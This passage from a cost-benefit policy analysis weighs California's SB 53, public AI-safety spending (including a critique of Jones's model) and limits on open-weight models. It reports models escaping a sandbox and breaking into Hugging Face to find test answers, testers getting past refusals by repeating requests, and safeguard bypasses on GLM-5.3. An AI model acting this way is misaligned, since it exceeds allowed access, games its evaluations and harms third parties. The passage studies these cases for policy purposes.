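California's Justice Department expected to spend $1.1 million on SB 53 in the first year and $2 million in each later year, according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses. Planning the public computing cluster that the law also provides for would cost another $2.5 million. The department assumed it would handle incident reports, which the final law assigns to the Office of Emergency Services, but its cost estimate is probably about right.

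Estimates of what developers spend are much weaker. Rinehart (2025), in *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, asked several chatbots how many hours a company would need to comply with the RAISE Act. Their answers ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and from 280 to 1,600 hours in each later year. These estimates are for a June 2025 draft that also required regular outside audits and banned deploying unreasonably risky models, so they are probably too high for the final act. Rinehart warns that official estimates of compliance costs tend to be too low.

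Over ten years, these hours would add up to between 3,590 and 17,210 for one company. The number of companies is uncertain, but Paul, Weiss' *Commerce proposes rule to collect frontier AI and computing cluster data* says federal officials expected a comparable reporting rule to cover no more than 15 companies. As an illustration, 15 companies would spend $16 million to $77 million at an assumed $300 an hour. California's own costs add about $22 million, for a total of roughly $40 million to $100 million.

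This leaves out court cases and the safety tests themselves, which the largest developers would mostly run anyway. The number of companies could also grow. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve companies that had published safety policies by December 2025, before SB 53 took effect. A cost of $1 billion over ten years would therefore be a very cautious assumption, and $100 million is a better estimate.

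### The break-even sum

If each of 340 million American lives is worth $10 million, together they are worth $3,400 trillion. The next table, also illustrative, shows how much a law must lower the chance of extinction, over the ten years in which people pay for it, to be worth its cost.

| Cost over ten years | Risk reduction needed (percentage points) | As a share of a 0.1% risk | As a share of a 50% risk |
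| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $100 million | 0.000003 | One part in 34,000 | One part in 17 million |
| $1 billion | 0.00003 | One part in 3,400 | One part in 1.7 million |
| $34 billion | 0.001 | One part in 100 | One part in 50,000 |

If the law costs $100 million, it must save ten American lives in expectation to justify that cost. Even if the risk is about 0.016% a decade, as the sceptical forecasters estimate, the law needs to remove only 1/5,400 of it. If only California's 39 million people are counted and the risk is 0.1%, the law must remove 1/3,900 of it.

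The calculation applies the $10 million figure, which is meant for small individual risks, to the death of everyone at once. Nobody knows whether that loss is worth exactly 340 million times one death, since it would also leave no one to recover or mourn. But the law changes each person's risk by only about three in 100 million, worth 30 cents, and the conclusion doesn't require a precise value. If the true value were a tenth as large, a $100 million law would still need to remove only 1/3,400 of a 0.1% risk to break even.

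### Slower innovation and entrenched incumbents

Paperwork may be the smallest cost of such a law. *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* (Perault and Ramaswamy, 2025) argues that many state AI bills, including proposals in California and New York, impose costs on the rest of the country that far outweigh their local benefits. The paper was written for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies. If a law lowered the chance of extinction, the rest of the country would benefit too, so a fair test has to count both costs and benefits nationally, as the table above does.

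The table below gives the most that the law can cost, including compliance, before it stops being worthwhile. The figures are illustrative.

| Share of the risk removed | Highest worthwhile cost at 0.1% | Highest worthwhile cost at 50% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One part in 100 | $34 billion | $17 trillion |
| One part in 1,000 | $3.4 billion | $1.7 trillion |
| One part in 10,000 | $340 million | $170 billion |
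| One part in 100,000 | $34 million | $17 billion |

If AI is worth $1 trillion a year to Americans, delaying all of its benefits by a day costs about $2.7 billion. At a 0.1% risk of catastrophe, a law that removes a thousandth of the risk is no longer worthwhile if it delays AI by more than about 30 hours. At 50%, a law that removes the same fraction could delay AI by about 20 months and still break even. So even a law this cheap could be justified at 50% but not at 0.1%, though a delay of about 30 hours is too short for anyone to measure.

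Still, SB 53 gives developers little reason to slow down. They don't need approval to release a model, and they can publish the required report on release day as part of a document they already produce. Serious delays would more likely come from indirect effects, such as lawyers holding up a release for fear of a lawsuit over a misleading statement, or fifty states each passing a slightly different law. California and New York both let officials accept compliance with equivalent federal reporting rules, which would reduce the duplication if Congress or a federal agency wrote such rules.

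The worry about incumbents fits other AI laws better than SB 53. Fortune's *America's AI regulatory patchwork is crushing startups and helping China* (2026) cites industry estimates that compliance adds about 17% to the cost of AI systems, and argues that small firms suffer most. Its examples include rules on hiring software, which apply to companies of every size. SB 53 exempts companies below the computing threshold and requires very little of frontier developers with revenues under $500 million. On the chatbots' figures, at $300 an hour, a company with just over $500 million in revenue would spend at most about $840,000 in the first year, less than 0.2% of its revenue. The computing threshold could start to catch smaller firms as computing gets cheaper, so the law requires California's Department of Technology to review the definitions every year.

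### Whether the law removes any risk

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks and confined the models to a sandbox, a computing environment with no route to the open internet. The models escaped through a previously unknown software flaw and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for the test's answers. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself, days before OpenAI traced it to its own test.

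A reporting law should bring this sort of accident to light, but SB 53 probably did not require OpenAI to report it. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, point out that three of the four kinds of reportable incident require actual harm, ranging from bodily injury to mass casualties or $1 billion in damage. The fourth requires deception that materially increases the risk of a catastrophe. The models may have used every means available without hiding anything, and it is hard to prove that the episode materially increased the risk.

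KQED says more firmly that the law excludes tests of this kind. Arnold and Llerena's reading seems closer to the text, because the law excludes only tests designed to bring out deception, and OpenAI designed this one to measure hacking. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state said the breach did not meet the reporting threshold.

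OpenAI disclosed the breach voluntarily. If the law had applied, the state could have required only the date, a short description, why the event qualified, and whether it involved internal use of a model. Arnold and Llerena list what officials would need to know to judge the danger, including how hard the sandbox was to escape and whether there had been earlier warnings. They also note that a company that must share its risk assessments, but need not make them thorough, has a reason to do fewer of them.

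A company can also weaken its own framework if it publishes the change and a justification. According to KQED, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause development if they approached certain danger points. The maximum fine is $1 million, which is tiny for companies that spend hundreds of millions on training a model.

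SB 53 would prevent extinction only if it produced a warning that nobody would otherwise have had, someone acted on the warning, and the action worked. Suppose, for illustration, that each step has a 1% chance of success. The law would then remove one millionth of the risk. That reduction is worth $3.4 million if the risk is 0.1%, which is much less than the law's $100 million cost, but $1.7 billion if the risk is 50%. If each step has a 5% chance, the law is worth $425 million even when the risk is 0.1%. At that level of risk, the law breaks even if each step has about a 3% chance.

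Removing even one part in 34,000 of the risk is therefore harder than it sounds. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% and expects officials to ignore the reports can reasonably conclude that the law is not worth its cost as protection against extinction. Someone who thinks the law has no effect at all should reject it as protection against extinction even if they put the risk at 50%.

### False assurance

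A law could be worse than no law if it persuaded people that the danger was under control. In his veto message, Newsom wrote that SB 1047 could give the public "a false sense of security" because it covered only the largest and most expensive models. SB 53 has a similar limit. The expert group whose advice shaped it also warned that people might mistake the results of safety tests for assurances of safety.

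Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments to the law narrowed who qualifies for its whistleblower protections. They apply only to employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who discovers a danger has to rely on California's older, more general whistleblower law, and may not realise this until after speaking up.

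False assurance does the most harm when the risk is high. If SB 53 raised the risk of catastrophe by one part in 100,000 of its existing level, it would add $34 million to the expected loss at a risk of 0.1% and $17 billion at 50%. People who think a catastrophe is likely therefore have more reason than sceptics to worry about a weak law, especially if it takes the place of a strong one. SB 53 doesn't seem to have prevented stronger rules in California so far. After the Hugging Face breach, Newsom asked for proposals to widen incident reporting, and at a hearing in October 2026 legislators questioned AI executives and called for broader safeguards (Leathley, 2026, *California lawmakers call for 'comprehensive' slate of AI safeguards and regulations*).

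### Benefits that do not depend on extinction

Most of the harms SB 53 covers are far less severe than extinction, so someone who doubts that AI will cause extinction may still expect some of them. Shulman and Thornley put the cost of COVID-19 to the United States at $16 trillion. If AI could help someone cause another pandemic that costly, a $100 million law would pay for itself by lowering the chance of one over the decade by one in 160,000. That reduction is easier to believe than an equally small one in the risk of extinction, because governments know how to respond to a warning about a pathogen or a cyberattack.

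The information may also be valuable whether it suggests the risk is high or low. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) presents SB 53 as an answer to a dilemma. Governments that regulate AI too early may lock in bad rules, and those that wait for proof may act too late. Evidence about how models behave and whether companies' precautions work would help with both problems. Someone who thinks the risk is 0.1% should want that evidence in part because it might prevent needlessly harsh regulation. A one in 10,000 chance of avoiding a mistake that costs $1 trillion is worth $100 million, which would cover the cost of the law. But this benefit requires reports with useful details, and according to the paper, California still needs to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

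### Support among people with low estimates

The 2023 survey of AI researchers gives some indirect evidence on whether people with low estimates of the risk favour precautions. About 70% of respondents said that society should give AI safety research more priority. The median estimate of the risk was 5%, so at least half of respondents put it at 5% or less. Even if everyone with a higher estimate wanted more safety research, at least two-fifths of those at 5% or below must have wanted it too. This is little evidence about people at 0.1%, and people who want more research may not support a reporting law.

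Political support for disclosure is broad, though votes and endorsements don't show how likely supporters think a catastrophe is. The California Assembly passed SB 53 by 45 votes to 7, although the state's Chamber of Commerce and several technology associations opposed it. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that usually favours free markets, published Rinehart's criticism of the RAISE Act in 2025, but in October 2026 its *Regulating the Frontier* called mandated transparency "the right starting point" because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can.

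## A large public programme of AI safety research

A government can make a research programme almost any size, so the probability of catastrophe may affect how much it should spend. Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, estimates the right amount in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025). He concludes that, under most of the assumptions he tests, a country should spend at least 1% of its gross domestic product (GDP) on reducing the risk every year for about a decade. In the United States that is more than $310 billion a year, according to Gilson (2026), who interviewed Jones for Stanford's business school.

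Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, also find that even a small chance of catastrophe justifies large spending on safety. Like Shulman and Thornley, Jones counts only people now alive. He assumes that someone will build advanced AI, and asks only how much to spend on making it safer. In his model the danger comes once, after about ten years, and kills everyone or no one. The probabilities below are therefore chances of extinction over a decade, unless stated otherwise.

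### The Covid-19 comparison

Jones compares the risk from AI with Covid-19, which killed roughly 0.3% of Americans. The United States lost nearly 4% of GDP during the pandemic as people stayed at home and businesses closed. Many AI experts put the risk from AI well above 0.3%, so a country that gave up that much output to fight Covid might reasonably give up at least as much to prevent extinction.

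Jones doesn't rely much on this. He notes that the pandemic was short and that nobody has shown that 4% was the right amount. In 2020 he and two other economists calculated that Americans would be willing to pay 28% of GDP to avoid a 0.44% risk of death.

Another weakness of the comparison is that the 0.3% is the share of people who died despite the precautions, whereas the 4% of GDP bought a reduction in deaths, which could have been larger or smaller than the number who died. Lashkari, in *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, adds that the deaths and costs of Covid were concrete, while what a country would get by investing in AI safety is much less clear. The comparison also fails at high probabilities. If spending rose in proportion to the risk, a 0.1% risk would justify spending 1.3% of one year's GDP, and a 50% risk would justify spending more than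 six years of GDP.

### How the model works

A typical person in Jones's model has an income *y* and gives up an amount *x* of it to make AI safer. In return, the person has a better chance of surviving to enjoy the rest of life, which has a value *V*. The person chooses *x* to maximise

*u*(*y* − *x*) + (1 − δ(*x*)) × β × *V*

Here *u* is the satisfaction that consumption brings, δ(*x*) is the chance of extinction after spending *x*, and β discounts the future by 1% a year. At the best level of spending, the last dollar lowers satisfaction now by as much as it raises the expected satisfaction from future life.

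The risk falls with spending according to

δ(*x*) = *p* × [(1 − φ) + φ × exp(−α*x*)]

where *p* is the risk if nobody spends anything, φ is the share of that risk that money can remove at all, and α is how quickly money removes it. Each further slice of spending removes the same fraction of whatever removable risk remains.

| Quantity | Baseline | Range in the simulations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Risk with no spending | 1% | 0% to 2% |
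| Share of the risk that unlimited spending could remove | 50% | 0% to 100% |
| Share of the removable risk that one year's GDP would remove | 50% | 0% to 99% |
| Value of a life | $10 million | $5 million to $15 million |
| Years until the danger arrives | 10 | 5 to 20 |

Jones sets the risk aversion coefficient at 2. A value of $10 million is about 180 years of an average American's consumption. Jones cuts this by a quarter because a 40-year-old with 40 years to live will have only 30 left when the danger arrives. Discounting then reduces it to about 122 years.

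With these values, Jones finds that the country should spend 8.3% of GDP a year if the risk is 0.5%, 15.8% if it is 1%, and 23.2% if it is 2%. Spending 15.8% removes two-thirds of the removable risk and leaves a 0.67% chance of extinction. If people also care about one future generation as large as the present population, the best amount rises from 15.8% to 29.5%.

Jones then runs 10 million simulations, each with values drawn at random from the ranges in the table. The best amount to spend averages 8.1% of GDP. It is at least 1% of GDP in 65% of runs, but zero in 33%. When the risk can be anything up to 10%, the average rises to 20.7% of GDP, and the share of runs in which the best amount is zero falls to 13%.

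### Where spending falls to zero

Zero is a possible answer because even the first dollar achieves only a limited amount. Spending is worthwhile only if

α × φ × *p* × *W* > 1

where *W* is the value of remaining life in years of consumption, about 122. Jones uses an approximation in which the left side is 3 at the baseline risk of 1%. At 0.1% it is ten times smaller, or 0.3, so he concludes that the country should spend nothing.

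The approximation slightly understates how effective the first dollars are. In the exact version, α is 6.93, and the left side is 4.2 at a 1% risk. It falls to 1 at the break-even probability, where *p* is about 0.24% (calculated for this report). Optimal spending rises from nothing at 0.24% to 8.3% of GDP at 0.5%. So on Jones's figures, someone who puts the risk at 0.1% and someone who puts it at 0.5% should disagree about whether to fund a programme larger than the American defence budget.

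### A problem with the units

These spending figures look far too high. In the baseline case, spending can remove at most half of a 1% risk, and a full year's GDP removes half of that, lowering the risk to 0.75%. Jones gives the same figure in slides from August 2025. At $10 million a life, that reduction is worth $25,000 to each person, while a year's GDP is about $85,000 a person. The country would get back about 30 cents for each dollar, yet the model's optimal spending is more than a year and a half of GDP over the decade.

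The model appears to measure the cost in units of ten years and the benefit in units of one year. Jones sets income over the whole ten-year period equal to 1, so one year's GDP is 0.1, but he measures the value of life in single years of consumption. The formula therefore treats ten years of income as one, which makes the spending look ten times cheaper than it is.

His other figures support the same conclusion. He calculates that removing all of the removable risk would be worth 60% of one year's GDP, but spending 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years would cost 158% of a year's GDP and remove only two-thirds of that risk.

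Counting all ten years raises the break-even probability from 0.24% to about 2.4%. Treating the spending as lasting only one year gives the same answer, because the country pays a tenth as much but buys much less safety. The next table compares the two versions. It includes Jones's results at 0.1%, 0.5%, 1% and 2%, and all the other results were calculated for this report.

| Extinction risk over ten years | Best yearly spending, Jones's units | Best yearly spending, all ten years counted |
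| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5% | 8.3% of GDP | 0 |
| 1% | 15.8% | 0 |
| 2% | 23.2% | 0 |
| 5% | 32.6% | 8.3% |
| 10% | 39.5% | 15.8% |
| 50% | 54.5% | 32.6% |

The correction would also raise the share of simulations that end in zero spending from 33% to roughly 85%, because the simulations allow risks of at most 2%.

Jones used the same equations and units in a January 2025 version of the paper, and the August slides repeat the results. In January 2026 Gilson still reported average spending of slightly more than 8% of GDP, with zero spending in about a third of the simulations. Andrew Leigh, an Australian minister, cited the 1% and 8% figures in a May 2026 lecture, which the Australian Treasury published as *The economics of human extinction* (2026).

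Jones also makes a simpler argument that does not have this problem. Avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, so if the danger comes within 20 years, people should be willing to pay about 5% of GDP a year. But that is the most they would pay to remove the whole risk, and Jones's baseline assumes that no amount of money could remove more than half of it. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), a set of slides for Stanford alumni, Jones acknowledges that the simpler argument leaves out how effective the spending would be.

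The difference between 0.24% and 2.4% matters because many estimates lie between them. If the 5% median in the 2023 survey of AI researchers refers to a century and the risk is evenly spread, it comes to about 0.5% a decade. That would justify a vast programme in Jones's units but none in the corrected ones. The concerned experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's study put the risk at 20% by 2100, or about 2.9% a decade if evenly spread, which would justify spending about 2% of GDP a year. Many of them probably expect most of the danger to come early, which would strengthen the case for spending.

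### How well the money works

Whether any spending is worthwhile depends on the probability of catastrophe multiplied by the effectiveness of research. Jones points out that if the risk, the share of it that research could remove, or the effect of spending a year's GDP on research were five times smaller, the best amount to spend would fall from 15.8% of GDP to zero.

With all ten years counted, someone who puts the risk at 50% should still spend nothing if they think research is less than about 1/21 as effective as Jones assumes. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% should start spending if they think research is 24 times as effective as Jones assumes.

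In Jones's model, a higher risk always raises the best amount to spend, but more effective research can lower it. If spending a year's GDP removed 80% of the removable risk instead of 50%, the best amount would fall from 15.8% to 12.5% of GDP, because less money would be needed to remove most of that risk. If it removed only 20%, the best amount would also fall, to 7.2%, because the money would achieve so little.

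Jones offers no evidence for the assumption that spending a year's GDP would remove half of the removable risk, and it is hard to see where evidence could come from, because no country has ever spent that much on a research problem. The assumption is also an odd basis for judging a programme of a few billion dollars, because it makes the estimated value of the first grant depend on a guess about the effect of spending thousands of times as much.

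### What funders spend now

Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists the main philanthropic funders. The totals below are sums of its figures.

| Funder | Donated in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) | $409 million | $1 billion |
| OpenAI Foundation | None | $250 million |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million |
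| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| Astralis Foundation | No figure | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million |
| Smaller funders | About $32 million | About $138 million |
| Total | About $570 million | About $1.85 billion |

The totals are rough, and the 2026 figure is probably too high. Some money appears twice because one funder passes it to another. Coefficient Giving's $1 billion is for catastrophic risks in general, and by November 2026 the OpenAI Foundation had not published a list of its grants for AI resilience. Much of the money also goes to policy work, training and new organisations instead of research. But the table leaves out government spending and what AI companies spend on their own safety teams.

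Government funding has grown too. According to *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, it overtook philanthropy around 2023, as Britain, Canada, Australia, the European Union and others set up institutes and programmes. But individual programmes are small. The British government's Alignment Project, which funds research on making AI systems do what people intend, pools just over £27 million from public and private backers. Canada's contribution supports four projects with up to $165,000 a year each (Brooks, 2026, *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*).

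The expected philanthropic total for 2026 is about 0.006% of American GDP, and Jones's minimum of 1% is nearly 170 times as much. He also suggests a smaller programme of $100 billion a year, or a third of 1% of GDP, which he calls easy to justify. That is 54 times the philanthropic total and would pay for hundreds of thousands of grants like the Canadian ones.

### Whether the first billions work better

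With the baseline values in Jones's risk function, the first $1 billion removes about 1/89,000 of the risk. After the country has spent $100 billion, the next billion is still 99.8% as effective.

Research rarely works like that, because funders usually choose the most promising projects first and early work can open up questions for later researchers. Jones uses a different assumption in a rule of thumb before he introduces the full model. He suggests that raising spending by 1% would plausibly lower the risk by at least 0.01% of its existing level. If that stays true at every level of spending, an extra dollar lowers the risk much more when little has already been spent.

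Under the rule, the best total to spend is 0.01 × *p* × *V*, where *V* is now the combined value of everyone's lives. At a risk of 1%, this is $1,000 a person, as Lashkari also calculates, though he marks that step with two question marks. For the whole American population, the total is $340 billion, or $34 billion a year over a decade. The next table, calculated for this report, compares the rule with Jones's model when all ten years are counted in the model.

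| Extinction risk over ten years | Best yearly spending in the corrected model | Best yearly spending under the rule of thumb |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 0 | $3.4 billion |
| 1% | 0 | $34 billion |
| 10% | $4.9 trillion | $340 billion |
| 50% | $10 trillion | $1.7 trillion |

(The rule ignores the growing sacrifice as people cut back their consumption, which would lower its last figure slightly.)

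If the rule is right, the probability of catastrophe determines how large the programme should be, and almost no estimate in the range justifies spending nothing. Even at 0.1%, the best amount is nearly twice what philanthropists expect to give in 2026. At the sceptical forecasters' 0.016% a decade, it is about $540 million a year, almost exactly what philanthropists gave in 2025. Governments and companies also spend money, so someone with that estimate could reasonably think the world already spends enough.

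From a base of $1.85 billion a year, an extra $1 billion spread over the decade would reduce the risk by about one part in 1,900, nearly 50 times as much as in Jones's full model. It would break even if the probability of catastrophe were about 0.06%. Raising spending to $100 billion a year would break even at 0.7% if a government judged the increase as a whole, but the last dollars would be worthwhile only above about 2.9%. Ord's objection to Shulman and Thornley's package also applies here, and it is a good reason to build a large programme in stages.

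The rule is also a guess. It cannot hold as spending approaches zero, because the risk would then rise without limit. And if total spending is already twice the philanthropic figure, the next billion would reduce the risk by half as much. But some such pattern of diminishing returns seems much more likely than the hundredth billion reducing the risk as much as the first.

Safety work could be far more effective still, according to a different model. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, imagines an AI company that divides its computing power between making its models more capable, making them safer, and serving customers. Over 18 months, its models advance from automating programming to outperforming the best human experts. The company initially devotes 5% of its computing power to safety. Gan asks what would happen if it moved computing power from serving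 customers to safety and did most of the extra safety work early.

Over the 18 months, customers would lose about two months' worth of services. In return, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 51%, or to 14% if it started at 25%. The second cut is smaller in percentage points, 11 rather than 24, but removes a larger share of the risk. Working early helps because the knowledge gained makes every later stage safer.

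Suppose, for illustration, that the same plan would also halve a very small risk, and that the lost services are worth $175 billion, about two months of AI's value at $1 trillion a year. The plan would then break even if the probability of catastrophe were about 0.01%. But Gan describes the results as a scenario built from judgments about risk, so they don't show that safety research works this well. They do show how much depends on its effectiveness. Gan assumes that a company can nearly halve the danger at a cost far below a year's GDP, which is what Jones needs to remove a quarter of it.

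The first billions may also not do much, partly because money may not be what limits the research. In September 2026 Coefficient Giving invited founders to start new safety organisations and offered some of them more than $200 million, which suggests that it has more money than organisations able to spend it well. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* finds that funding and research activity rarely move together. Interpretability research, which studies how neural networks work inside, attracted about 37 times as much scientific attention as its roughly $1 million in grants would predict. If researchers would have done much of this work anyway, a public programme would add less than its budget suggests.

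Safety research can also make AI more capable. A method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it more useful, and may speed up development of the next model. Lashkari doubts that anyone can cleanly separate investment in safety from the pace of AI development, because most proposals for safety investment also affect that pace. Gan finds that committing a fixed share of computing power to safety has little downside in most of the cases tested, but that these side effects make the downside harder to predict. A programme that raised the risk on balance would do the most harm if the risk is already high, as would a falsely reassuring law.

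A first programme of a few billion dollars a year is therefore easier to justify than the model's average return per dollar suggests. It could be worthwhile even at a 0.1% risk if the money goes to neglected work and good researchers are available. Jones's $100 billion a year would be justified only with a risk of several percent over the decade or much better evidence that the research works.

### Who would pay

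Jones does not say which government should pay. Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, accepts that society should invest heavily but doubts that it will, because a country that pays to prevent extinction also protects every other country, so other governments may prefer to wait for it to pay. During the pandemic, by contrast, people who stayed at home mainly protected themselves, and governments could give vaccines to their own citizens first.

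Chevalier compares AI with asteroids, which could also kill people everywhere. She estimates that the United States spent about $3 billion over a decade and halved its risk from a devastating strike. The cost was about $750,000 for each life this was expected to save, a tenth of the $7.5 million that Jones's method would allow. She takes this as a sign that countries spend much less on preventing extinction than their own value of life would justify. If voters valued protection from extinction at a tenth of the usual rate, the corrected break-even probability in Jones's model would rise to about 24%.

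The inference is weak, though. The low cost per life may only mean that asteroid defence was a bargain, unless spending more would have saved lives at the same price. Chevalier also counts a strike on any American city as killing everyone in the country, which understates the cost per life. Public opposition was not the obstacle, since only 9% of Americans in a 2023 survey thought NASA should not defend the planet from asteroids.

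Counting foreigners' lives would instead lower the break-even probability. About one in 24 people in the world is American. If the United States valued every life in the world at $10 million, the corrected break-even probability would fall from 2.4% to about 0.1%. Few governments value foreign lives that highly, but the kind of cost-sharing agreement Thornley suggested could have some of the same effect. In his lecture, Leigh similarly describes survival as a global public good that each country hopes others will fund.

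Spending on this scale has a precedent in American efforts to prevent and limit climate change, which Lashkari puts at between 0.6% and 1.2% of GDP. Some proposals would draw the money from the AI industry. In 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had then secured to research on controlling superintelligence, and in 2024 a group of researchers led by Yoshua Bengio called for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use. Jones suggests a tax on the specialised chips that train and run AI models. The tax would pay for research but also make AI development more expensive, so a government would have to take into account any benefits of AI that the tax delayed.

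## Restricting the release of open-weight models

A reporting law or research programme that achieves nothing mostly wastes money. A restriction on open-weight models could cause more harm, because the openness that helps criminals also helps the people who defend against them. Restricting these models to reduce one danger from AI can therefore increase another.

### What a restriction would do

A model's weights are the numbers, learned in training, that determine how it turns a question into an answer. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their strongest models private. Customers use these closed models through the company's service, so the company can watch for misuse, ban users or withdraw a model. If a developer publishes the weights, anyone can download the model, run it on their own computers and modify it.

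Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) lists the benefits of open-weight models in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026). Users can keep their data private, adapt the model to their own task and pay only for computing. They can also rely on the model, because nobody else can change it or switch it off. Some safety research is possible only with access to the weights.

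A government could ban the publication of weights above some level of ability, or require a licence. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* (2026) proposes requiring every model, open or closed, to pass safety tests before it can enter the American market. Officials could instead restrict use. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) describes a draft plan that would have let companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for breaches. Officials who feared stifling innovation blocked the plan, but interest in a ban returned after the Chinese company Moonshot launched a powerful model, Kimi K3, in July 2026. For now, American policy leans against restriction. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that the White House's AI framework leaves out open models, and The Star's *Congress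 advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) describes legislation to promote American ones.

### How limiting access can weaken resilience

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, describes two possible futures. In one, AI is a powerful but ordinary technology whose worst effects come from people using it for their own ends. In the other, AI becomes a superintelligence that escapes human control. Limiting powerful AI to a few organisations that governments can watch makes sense if superintelligence is coming, but if AI is a normal technology, it concentrates power and weakens resilience, meaning society's capacity to limit and recover from harm.

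They argue that when many products depend on one model, an attacker who finds a flaw in it can exploit all of them, as worms did with Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. They also say that a country that relies on keeping AI scarce is badly prepared if a thief leaks the weights or a rival trains an equally good model, and that defenders need strong models to find flaws in their own systems before attackers do. Tools that search software for flaws faster than any human have been free for years and are now a standard part of defence.

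Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that developers can build a model that refuses harmful requests. A model that writes a persuasive email has no information about whether the user is selling shoes or stealing passwords. Narayanan and Kapoor would put the main defences outside the model, in email filters, secure browsers and checks on orders for dangerous biological materials.

They accept that these policies conflict. Reporting rules and whistleblower protections help in either future, but open releases could make a superintelligence harder to control. They advise governments to encourage openness cautiously and be ready to change course. Elsewhere they make the bolder claim that limiting access worsens even the danger from superintelligence, because it encourages developers to give AI systems more autonomy and access to data. This is less convincing, because a law against publishing weights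 doesn't require anyone to give a closed model more autonomy.

### Whether people can accept the reasons

Narayanan and Kapoor also object on grounds of legitimacy. In an earlier essay, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they argue that a state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They say a government owes an especially good explanation for a policy that imposes large and uneven burdens, and they give restricting open releases as an example. A start-up that builds on a free model would lose a lot, while a company selling access to a closed model might gain. Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* (2026) quotes David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House, accusing the leading closed labs of wanting the government to eliminate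 their open-source competition.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that estimates of the probability of catastrophe can't provide the explanation. Insurers can count past car crashes, and astronomers can calculate the odds of an asteroid strike from physics, but extinction by AI has no past cases and no reliable theory. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the middle half of AI experts' estimates of extinction by 2100 ran from 0.25% to 12%. A forecaster's good track record doesn't help much either. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that it could take about a hundred million forecasts to detect the flaw in a forecaster who is perfect except for never giving a probability below 1%.

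A reader replied under the essay that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions would increase it. Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on whoever wants to limit freedom, which is a reasonable rule for governments. But leaving models unrestricted can also harm people who never agreed to the risk, such as the customers of a bank that a criminal hacks with an open-weight model.

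*Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention* (2026) says that a restriction needs a stronger justification if it acts before anyone has shown the harm, burdens people who did not cause it, or bypasses normal lawmaking. The paper notes that the US government once tried to restrict encryption software on the grounds that it would help criminals. Courts and later administrations undid the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking.

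This argument is strongest against a ban justified only by a disputed risk of extinction. Evidence of crimes people have already committed with open models would give a government reasons that someone who doubts the extinction risk could accept.

### Weights that nobody can recall

Once a company has published a model's weights, it can no longer block criminals from using the model or repair its safeguards. AISI concludes that publishing a model with dangerous abilities creates a "persistent and irreversible risk of misuse".

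AISI tested how far open models lag behind closed ones at hacking, using 70 short tasks and a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, matched closed models from four months earlier on the short tasks and from almost seven months earlier on the network attack. For most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. Safeguards barely slowed the testers. When DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese model, refused a task, they repeated the request until it complied. A long run on the simulated network cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Real attacks would be harder because the simulation had no human defenders.

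Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, was so good at hacking that the company held back its weights for two weeks to strengthen the safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The delay did little good. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get past the safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts. None of these techniques worked on protected versions of Anthropic's Claude. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but American government testers also rated GLM-5.3 the most capable open model at hacking.

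Attackers have used open models for serious crimes. In late September 2026 someone began breaking into South Korean banks and other financial firms. Smalley (2026), in *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks*, reports that the breaches exposed the data of at least 68,000 people at seven or more institutions. Park (2026), in *Banks race to ramp up AI defenses as deposits fall after cyberattacks*, adds that demand deposits at the five largest banks fell by about 20 trillion won, or 3%, in 11 days. (Customers moved this money; the hacker did not steal it.)

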